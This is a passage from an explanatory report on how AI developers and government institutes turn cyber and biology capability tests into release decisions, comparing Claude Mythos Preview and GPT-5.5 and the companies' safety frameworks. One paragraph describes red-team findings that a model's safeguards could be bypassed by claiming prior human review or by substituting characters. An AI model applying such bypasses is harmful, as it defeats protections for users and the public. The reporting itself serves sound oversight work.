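# Same Test Results, Different Release Decisions: How AI Developers Judge Acceptable Risk

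## From a test result to a release decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before releasing one, the developer tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now run similar tests on models from competing developers.

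Tests provide evidence about what a model can do, but deciding whether the risk is acceptable takes a separate judgment, which developers have mostly made themselves. A developer can offer the model to anyone (general release), offer it only to selected users (limited release) or keep it inside the company (withholding). Developers with similar evidence can choose differently. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on tests of cyberattack skill, but the companies released them on very different terms.

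### What the tests measure, and who runs them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field such as cyberattack, biology or AI research itself. A capability finding is the conclusion testers draw from the evaluation, before anyone asks whether the result is acceptable. Evaluation methods vary widely. Britain's AI Security Institute has specialists in a given threat work through a detailed scenario with a model. It also runs studies, designed much like randomised controlled trials, that measure whether using AI makes novices or computer science undergraduates more successful at potentially harmful tasks.

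Developers do much of this testing themselves, which is part of the reason the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reports that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to a note in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

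Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the Biden administration set it up in 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could no longer read its reports on new models.

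Neither institute was set up to approve or reject models. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The AI Security Institute has since repeated that its tests are not "government safety certificates". According to techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, developers still decide whether to release their systems. The institutes test models but do not set standards that developers must meet. By contrast, ABC News reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards for carmakers.

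### What the CAISI agreements cover

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government can take part.

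According to the announcement, developers frequently give testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because the testers want to learn what the model can do and not just what its filters let through. The resulting finding therefore describes a version that ordinary customers will not use. It is evidence about capability, and someone still has to work out how the restored safeguards affect the danger.

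In its announcement, NIST lists information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clearer understanding of AI within government as the purposes of the agreements. It mentions no power to approve, delay or block the release of a model. SecureWorld also describes participation as voluntary, and gives an example of what a finding can lead to under such terms. Earlier work between the center and Anthropic showed that a user could get past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses, but no outsider ruled on whether it could sell the model.

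*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept the same arrangement on paper. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber skill. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

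Release decisions soon became less voluntary. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said it was restricting its new GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved.

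How much the developer still decides has been disputed ever since. A White House official told CNBC in July that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". But two people familiar with the matter said in the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government now dictated which companies got early access. The official's account matches the text of the executive order, but the events of June fit the other account better. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. Three bills then before Congress would give the government an explicit power to block dangerous models, but none had become law.

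Washington's interventions are hard to use as a guide to acceptable risk because so little of the reasoning is public. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord with Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Access to shared evidence also looks less secure than it did in the spring. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration asked for the delay so that it had time to make US systems secure before partners received the models.

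### Thresholds that each company sets for itself

The developers' own rules go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will test its models and what it will do when they become dangerous. The framework was to state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. According to the UK government, which announced the commitments, each company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measure could keep a risk below that threshold.

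That last promise is strong, but its force depends on where the thresholds are set, and each company sets its own. The law firm summary Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the thresholds as those at which risks would be deemed "by it", meaning the company, to be intolerable. Companies were to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nothing required them to set the same thresholds.

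The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations at the summit agreed, for the first time, to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. But the companies had committed to publish their own thresholds by a follow-up summit in France in early 2025, so they went ahead individually.

The word "risk" is often attached to different kinds of threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains the main types. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a safety framework requires more safeguards or a halt. The forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The forum's example is the maximum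 probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour that aviation regulators set.

Most AI safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which the forum acknowledges is a compromise. Aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and failure modes that engineers understand well. AI developers have little history to go on, and their models may fail in new ways, so their risk estimates are unreliable, while capabilities are at least easier to test. But a capability threshold doesn't account for who will have the model, what the filters will stop or what those users could already do without it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold therefore still has most of the release decision to work out.

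### The chain from finding to decision

A release decision depends on the capability finding and five further judgments: the threshold, the standard of proof, the safeguards, the baseline and the risk tolerance. In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each submit a new model to the same institute. The institute finds that each model, with safeguards switched off, takes full control of a simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts without human help.

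*Threshold.* Each developer compares the finding with the level of ability described in its safety framework. Suppose both frameworks, in identical words, require extra safeguards once a model can attack a well-defended company network from start to finish on its own.

The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before a developer treats the threshold as crossed. The simulated network had no security staff watching it, so the test doesn't show what would happen on a well-defended one. Alder assumes the worst unless a test rules it out, so it treats the threshold as crossed. Birch does not, because it requires a demonstration that the model can succeed against an active defence. Birch could now release the model with its ordinary filters, but suppose it continues the assessment as a precaution. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien reported that the company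 said the model did not cross its own risk threshold, but cited remaining uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

*Safeguards*, such as misuse filters, limited access and security for the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy), reduce the harm a capable model can do. The risk that remains after the developer accounts for them is the residual risk. Suppose both companies believe that a year of general release with no safeguards would carry a 10% chance of causing an attack that costs $1 billion. The expected harm, probability times damage, is then $100 million. Alder thinks its filters would halve that chance to 5%, which would reduce the expected harm to $50 million. Birch expects its filters to cut the chance by nine-tenths, to 1%, which would reduce the expected harm to $10 million.

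*Baseline.* A developer can count all of the residual risk or only the marginal risk, which is the part its release adds to a baseline, often the models already available. Alder counts all of it. Birch estimates that four-fifths of the remaining risk would exist anyway, because attackers can already buy a rival's model, so it counts only 0.2%, or $2 million. Such arguments are common in practice. O'Brien reported that the security expert Alex Stamos criticised the government's action against Fable 5 partly on the grounds that research on the model had revealed no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models.

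*Risk tolerance* is how much expected harm a decision-maker accepts in return for the benefits of release. If both companies accept up to $10 million, Alder's $50 million is far over the limit and Birch's $2 million is well under it.

Alder offers its model only to selected network defenders, while Birch puts its model on general release. Both started with the same test result (4 successes in 10), framework wording and tolerance, but their estimates of the harm to be weighed differ by a factor of 25.

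Real developers seldom have figures this neat, for the reasons the Frontier Model Forum gives, and they do much of their reasoning in words. The arithmetic still helps to separate disagreements that more evidence could narrow from those it could not. Alder and Birch could hire outsiders to attack both sets of filters and count how often the attacks get through. If they then agreed that the filters stop nine-tenths of the danger, and also agreed to ignore what rivals sell, each would face an expected harm of $10 million. But suppose Alder would accept only $5 million and Birch would accept $20 million, because Birch puts a higher value on helping hospitals and banks defend themselves with the model. Birch would release and Alder would not, and running the institute's test again would not resolve their disagreement.

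## One test and two release decisions: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying subscribers. Because the models scored about the same on the AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests, the two releases look like a real version of Alder and Birch. How well they fit that example depends on how close the results were and whether the companies released the versions the institute had tested.

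### The tasks and the simulated network

The institute's main test set has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the harder tasks cover reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), flaws in how programs handle memory, attacks on cryptography, and disguised malware. The current frontier models had all solved the basic tasks by February 2026, so only the harder levels could still show differences between them.

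Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. The institute also built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts without any login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

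The network is an easier target than many real ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the network has no active defenders and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. It reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5.5.

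### What the scores settle

On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. The institute averages results over five attempts at each task, and the published percentages are consistent with a set of 21 expert tasks, or 105 attempts per model. If there were 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times.

Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The institute put a margin of ±8.0 percentage points on GPT-5.5's score and ±8.7 on Mythos Preview's. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of 8.0² + 8.7², or about 12 points, four times the difference. Even that is probably too narrow, because the published margins look like standard errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an earlier GPT-5.5 score from the institute of 66.7%, with a margin of ±15.9, about the size of a 95% interval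 for 21 tasks. If they are standard errors, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 20 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 26 points in GPT-5.5's.

On the simulated network, GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Ten attempts reveal little about a success rate. Suppose a model's true rate is *p*. In about 95% of ten-attempt tests, the observed share of successes will fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10). A 95% interval collects every value of *p* for which the actual result would fall inside that range. For 2 of 10, its ends are the solutions of

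(0.2 − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/10,

which are 0.057 and 0.510. GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The same calculation for Mythos Preview gives about 11% to 60%. If the true rates really were 20% and 30%, the institute would need about 290 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

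The results are much better evidence that both models can complete the attack at all. One unaided completion is enough to show that, and no model before Mythos Preview had done so. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. If a capability threshold depends only on whether a model can carry out such an attack, 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 lead to the same conclusion.

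The difference also matters little to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance. GPT-5.5's earlier results on the expert tasks show the same effect. It scored 66.7% on single attempts and 90.5% when the institute counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The success rate of each attempt would matter more on a defended network, where a failed attempt might alert the security staff.

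"About the same" can therefore mean either that a test found no clear difference between the models or that no important difference exists. The institute found only the first, which is weaker. For a release decision, a developer can treat two results as the same only if the test could have detected a difference large enough to change the decision. A test can't do that if its result is compatible with success rates of both 10% and 50% and the developer would treat those rates differently.

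### How the finding moved

The numbers changed within weeks. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

| Where the result appeared | Model | Expert tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, April | Mythos Preview, early version | 73% | 3 of 10 |
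| OpenAI, 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 1 of 10 |
| The Decoder | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| The Decoder | Mythos Preview, early version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| AI Security Institute, May | GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| AI Security Institute, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |

Going by the April documents, Mythos Preview was about six points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks. In the later comparison, GPT-5.5 was about three points ahead. Both gaps are well within the margins of error, so the change of leader means little.

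The jump to 6 of 10 came when the institute tested a different checkpoint, meaning a copy of the model saved at a different point in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview confirms that the outside cyber tests it describes used "an early snapshot". *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares the two versions and finds that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill and the later one was much stronger. Anthropic's partners received the later version, so the comparison that made the two models look equal used a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic did not release.

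On its own, 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 is still weak evidence of a difference. If the two models were equally capable, chance would split their nine successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed all ten. Taking the two ranges together, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

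The token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can process in one attempt, can also create or remove a difference between models. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit. For a separate comparison with older models, it allowed only 2.5 million per task. Under that cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so for only five. When the institute removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too.

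A tie can also mean that the tasks are too easy. Epoch AI points out that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were close to the maximum, which left little room for the stronger model to score higher. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. On this index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but the central estimates are about four months apart.

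Even scores on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 26%. Irregular told Epoch AI that developers' scores on it were comparable, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an announcement of a later model, notes that each company's scores come from unique tasks. Results also depend on how testers count successes. OpenAI runs 15 simulated attack scenarios of its own and marks a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14. Under a similar rule, every result in the last column of the table would be a pass.

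Different institutes can also form different impressions of one model. Specialists from CAISI, the American institute, tested GPT-5.5's cyber skills and saw only a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the British institute's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, which GPT-5.3-Codex had never done. Both observations could be correct, because a small improvement in each skill can be enough for a model to finish a long attack that its predecessor failed near the end.

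### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic chose a limited release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and its terms restricted the model to cybersecurity work.

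The company's main reason was that the model had found and exploited flaws in real software. It had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's developers do not yet know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

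After finding a flaw, an attacker must write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system should not allow. In the Anthropic publication *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for avoiding a general release. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into exploits and then join these into complete attacks.

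According to a footnote in the system card, the decision against general release "does not stem from" the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It judged the risk of cyberattacks separately, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision from Anthropic's published rules alone.

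### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI chose general release for GPT-5.5. It launched the model on 23 April and added it the next day to its API, the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity, which Quartz (2026) describes as one tier below "Critical".

To check that the model fell short of Critical, OpenAI had it look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. GPT-5.5 kept up research campaigns for several days and produced some credible leads, including some that gave it partial control over a program's behaviour. It did not produce a complete working exploit without help. OpenAI thought the model's weak point was judgment, since it struggled to decide which leads deserved more work and to turn crashes into something an attacker could use. The company took the results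 as evidence that the model should be classified as High rather than Critical.

A High rating still meant extra safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests, and added an automated monitor that blocks high-risk answers and a process for investigating suspicious accounts. At launch, it warned of stricter filters that "some users may find annoying initially", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. An internal review group concluded that the safeguards reduced the risks enough for release.

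GPT-5.5 is generally available, but what it will help with depends on who is using it. The default version blocks requests to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale or to chain exploits together. Security professionals can get fewer refusals by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a third level of access for defenders of critical infrastructure. The new version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was meant to be more permissive, but OpenAI did not expect it to be significantly more capable.

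The two decisions were therefore more alike than their labels suggest, since both companies reserved the most dangerous uses for people they had vetted. Anthropic gave these people more freedom than OpenAI did, monitoring its partners' use of Mythos Preview but not blocking requests that triggered its filters. The main difference was that OpenAI offered the public a filtered version of GPT-5.5, while Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public in any form.

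### Did the companies have the same finding?

Each company had evidence from its own tests as well as the institute's results. In the companies' tests, Anthropic's model successfully attacked real software, while OpenAI's model fell short when the company tried to get it to do something similar.

These tests also differed. In one of Anthropic's, Mythos Preview had to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. It succeeded far more reliably than earlier Claude models, but Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. OpenAI's conclusion concerned software in its standard configuration, which is harder to attack. The early version of Mythos Preview also failed an outside test in which it had to find new ways out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. So the companies' findings differ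 partly because of how they tested. The Linux attack is harder to attribute to test conditions, because it gave complete control of a machine running real software.

Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that the released Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It was less sure how much Mythos Preview had advanced in finding flaws. When the model examined curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems any better than earlier tools had.

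The pair is therefore a poor example of one finding leading to opposite choices. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploit development, which Anthropic gave as a main reason for limiting access, and the first round of shared tests did not reveal that advantage. The difference in capability probably explains part of the difference in release, but it can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 could also take over a simulated company network by itself, and OpenAI considered it safe enough to release to the public with filters.

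### Other explanations

Different confidence in safeguards probably explains much of the rest. The institute found weaknesses in GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. OpenAI then updated them and judged them sufficient, although the institute could not verify the final version. Anthropic said in April that it needed better safeguards before it could release a model like Mythos Preview widely. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it added that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model that capable.

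Anthropic's next release supports the explanation that missing safeguards had been the obstacle. The following week, it launched Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, for the public. The company says it developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. But the timing is hard to reconcile with how far off such safeguards had seemed on 2 June. Anthropic soon had to take both models offline under the government's directive.

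Anthropic also wanted to give defenders time. By June its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and patching them had become the bottleneck. Epoch AI found that the number of newly published high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI notes that some of that increase may reflect the money spent on searching, but defenders had to fix the flaws whichever model found them.

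A head start helps defenders only while attackers lack a comparable tool. If the public version of GPT-5.5 had been as useful to attackers as Mythos Preview, the head start would have lasted 16 days. Anthropic kept its restriction after GPT-5.5 came out, and in June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It still predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Both the restriction and the prediction make sense if Anthropic thought GPT-5.5 was less capable or that OpenAI's filters would stop most attackers, but Anthropic's statement about other developers' safeguards counts against the second explanation.

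The Decoder raises a less flattering possibility, that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. The prices give this some support. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, while SecurityBrief Asia lists GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. A company short of computing capacity would have reason to charge a lot for a demanding model and to limit who could use it, though the prices don't show what either model costs to run.

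But a developer can still put an expensive model on general sale. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power for each answer, through its API at $30 and $180, more than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have done the same and let the price limit demand. When it did release Fable 5 to the public, it charged $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic may have been waiting for a model that was cheaper to serve, but the lower price fits the safeguards explanation equally well. Computing supply may have made a limited release easier to accept, but the prices don't show that it was the reason.

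The evidence of commercial motives is also circumstantial. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Anthropic's strongest model, and the claim that the model was too dangerous to sell attracted attention that an ordinary launch might not have. But Anthropic also gave up sales to the public for two months and promised $100 million in credits. OpenAI had a simpler incentive, because a general release brought in revenue immediately and its closest rival was not selling a comparable model to the public. That incentive does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards, and the company had already sold two models that it classified as High in cybersecurity.

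That leaves the possibility that the companies accept different amounts of risk. Their documents emphasise different things. OpenAI did not want to "centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves", so it counted wide access as a benefit in itself. Anthropic started with organisations whose failure would do the most damage. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, which suggests that the companies disagreed more about how soon to give access than about who should have it.

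Neither company published an estimate of the harm it expected from general release, or of the harm it would have accepted. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic tolerated less risk than OpenAI or had less confidence in the available filters. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 suggests that the difference in tolerance was modest. The company warned that the new model's safeguards were not perfect but still put it on general release, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.5 in April.

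## Where each developer draws the line

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.5 depended on whether the model had reached the higher of the two levels in its safety framework. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not follow from its own framework. The two frameworks differ in which fields they cover, how they describe dangerous abilities, and what they require of the company once a model has them.

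Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company still used its thresholds to classify a new model in September.

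### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, and this year it added lower "tracked" levels for some risks. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that a deployment is safe enough. It also recommends how well a company should protect the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher numbers mean stronger security.

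For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives only the company's own plans, because Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

| Field | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | **Known weapons:** significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using them. *Response:* misuse filters, exemptions for trusted users, security against theft. **Novel weapons:** replacing a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team. *Response:* at least the same protections, over more uses. | **High:** meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats. *Response:* safeguards before release, stronger security. **Critical:** enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat,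 or making a regulated or novel one without human help. *Response:* halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. | **Tracked:** help that creates a material risk of attacks with significant harm. *Response:* assess residual risk. **Critical:** help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. *Response:* safety case, security level 2+. |
| Cyberattack | No threshold. | **High:** automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. *Response:* safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use, stronger security. **Critical:** writing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or running novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. *Response:* halt, as above. | **Critical:** enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm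 on a severe scale. *Response:* safety case, security level 2+. |
| AI research | Replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress. *Response:* ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports. | **High:** the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer for every researcher. *Response:* stronger security. **Critical:** fully automated AI research. *Response:* halt, as above. | **Acceleration:** AI progress substantially faster than in the past. *Response:* safety case, security level 3. **Automation:** doing all the work of any team that improves AI. *Response:* safety case, security level 4. |

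Only OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development when a model reaches a fixed level of ability. Google DeepMind makes further development depend on adequate security for the model's weights, but its conditions on filters and monitoring apply only to deployment. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Its remaining commitments to delay a model depend partly on what its rivals do, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

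In April, the companies differed mainly in whether they chose a limited or a general release, but no threshold in the table automatically leads to a limited one. Google DeepMind treats deployment scale as one factor in the residual risk. Anthropic and OpenAI require safeguards and then decide whether those safeguards are good enough for the planned release.

The companies also define disaster differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk with examples, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figures.

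OpenAI (2026) gives a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet this definition but would fall far short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet the newer document's upper tiers for biology and cyberattack repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI therefore probably did not set its capability thresholds by calculating how much harm each level of ability would cause.

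### Descriptions instead of test scores

Every trigger in the table describes an ability rather than a score on a named test, so someone at the company has to decide whether the test results show that the model has that ability.

Anthropic moved away from preset tests in October 2024. It had concluded that they could miss new dangers or trigger the requirements too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Since then, it has relied on a broader argument about what a model can do. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that with so much left to argument, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

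The other two companies use scores as warnings. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert opinion, to warn it that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a new tier. A high score doesn't establish that the model has a dangerous ability, though a low one can help rule it out. OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment.

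A fixed score would make decisions easier to predict, but a developer might not want one because small differences in test results can change which models it covers. In the spring tests, a rule requiring extra safeguards for models that scored at least 70% on the British institute's expert cyber tasks would have applied only to Mythos Preview on the April figures and only to GPT-5.5 on the later ones, though the gap between the two models was too small to mean much either time.

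Fixed tests also become outdated. When OpenAI assessed Astra, which it released in September 2026, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was worried the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. A framework that named ExploitBench in 2025 would have needed a new test, and probably a new passing score, by the time OpenAI assessed Astra.

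Descriptions last longer because they refer to the danger itself. "Create known biological or chemical threats" will mean roughly the same thing in five years, whatever tests exist by then. But when a description uses phrases such as "meaningful assistance" or "significantly help", the company must decide how much help is enough.

### One biology finding under three frameworks

Suppose an institute recruits biology graduates who have never handled a dangerous pathogen. Half use a new model with its filters removed, and half use an ordinary search engine. Both groups attempt a harmless stand-in for a ten-stage weapons protocol. The graduates with the model typically complete eight stages, while those with the search engine typically complete three.

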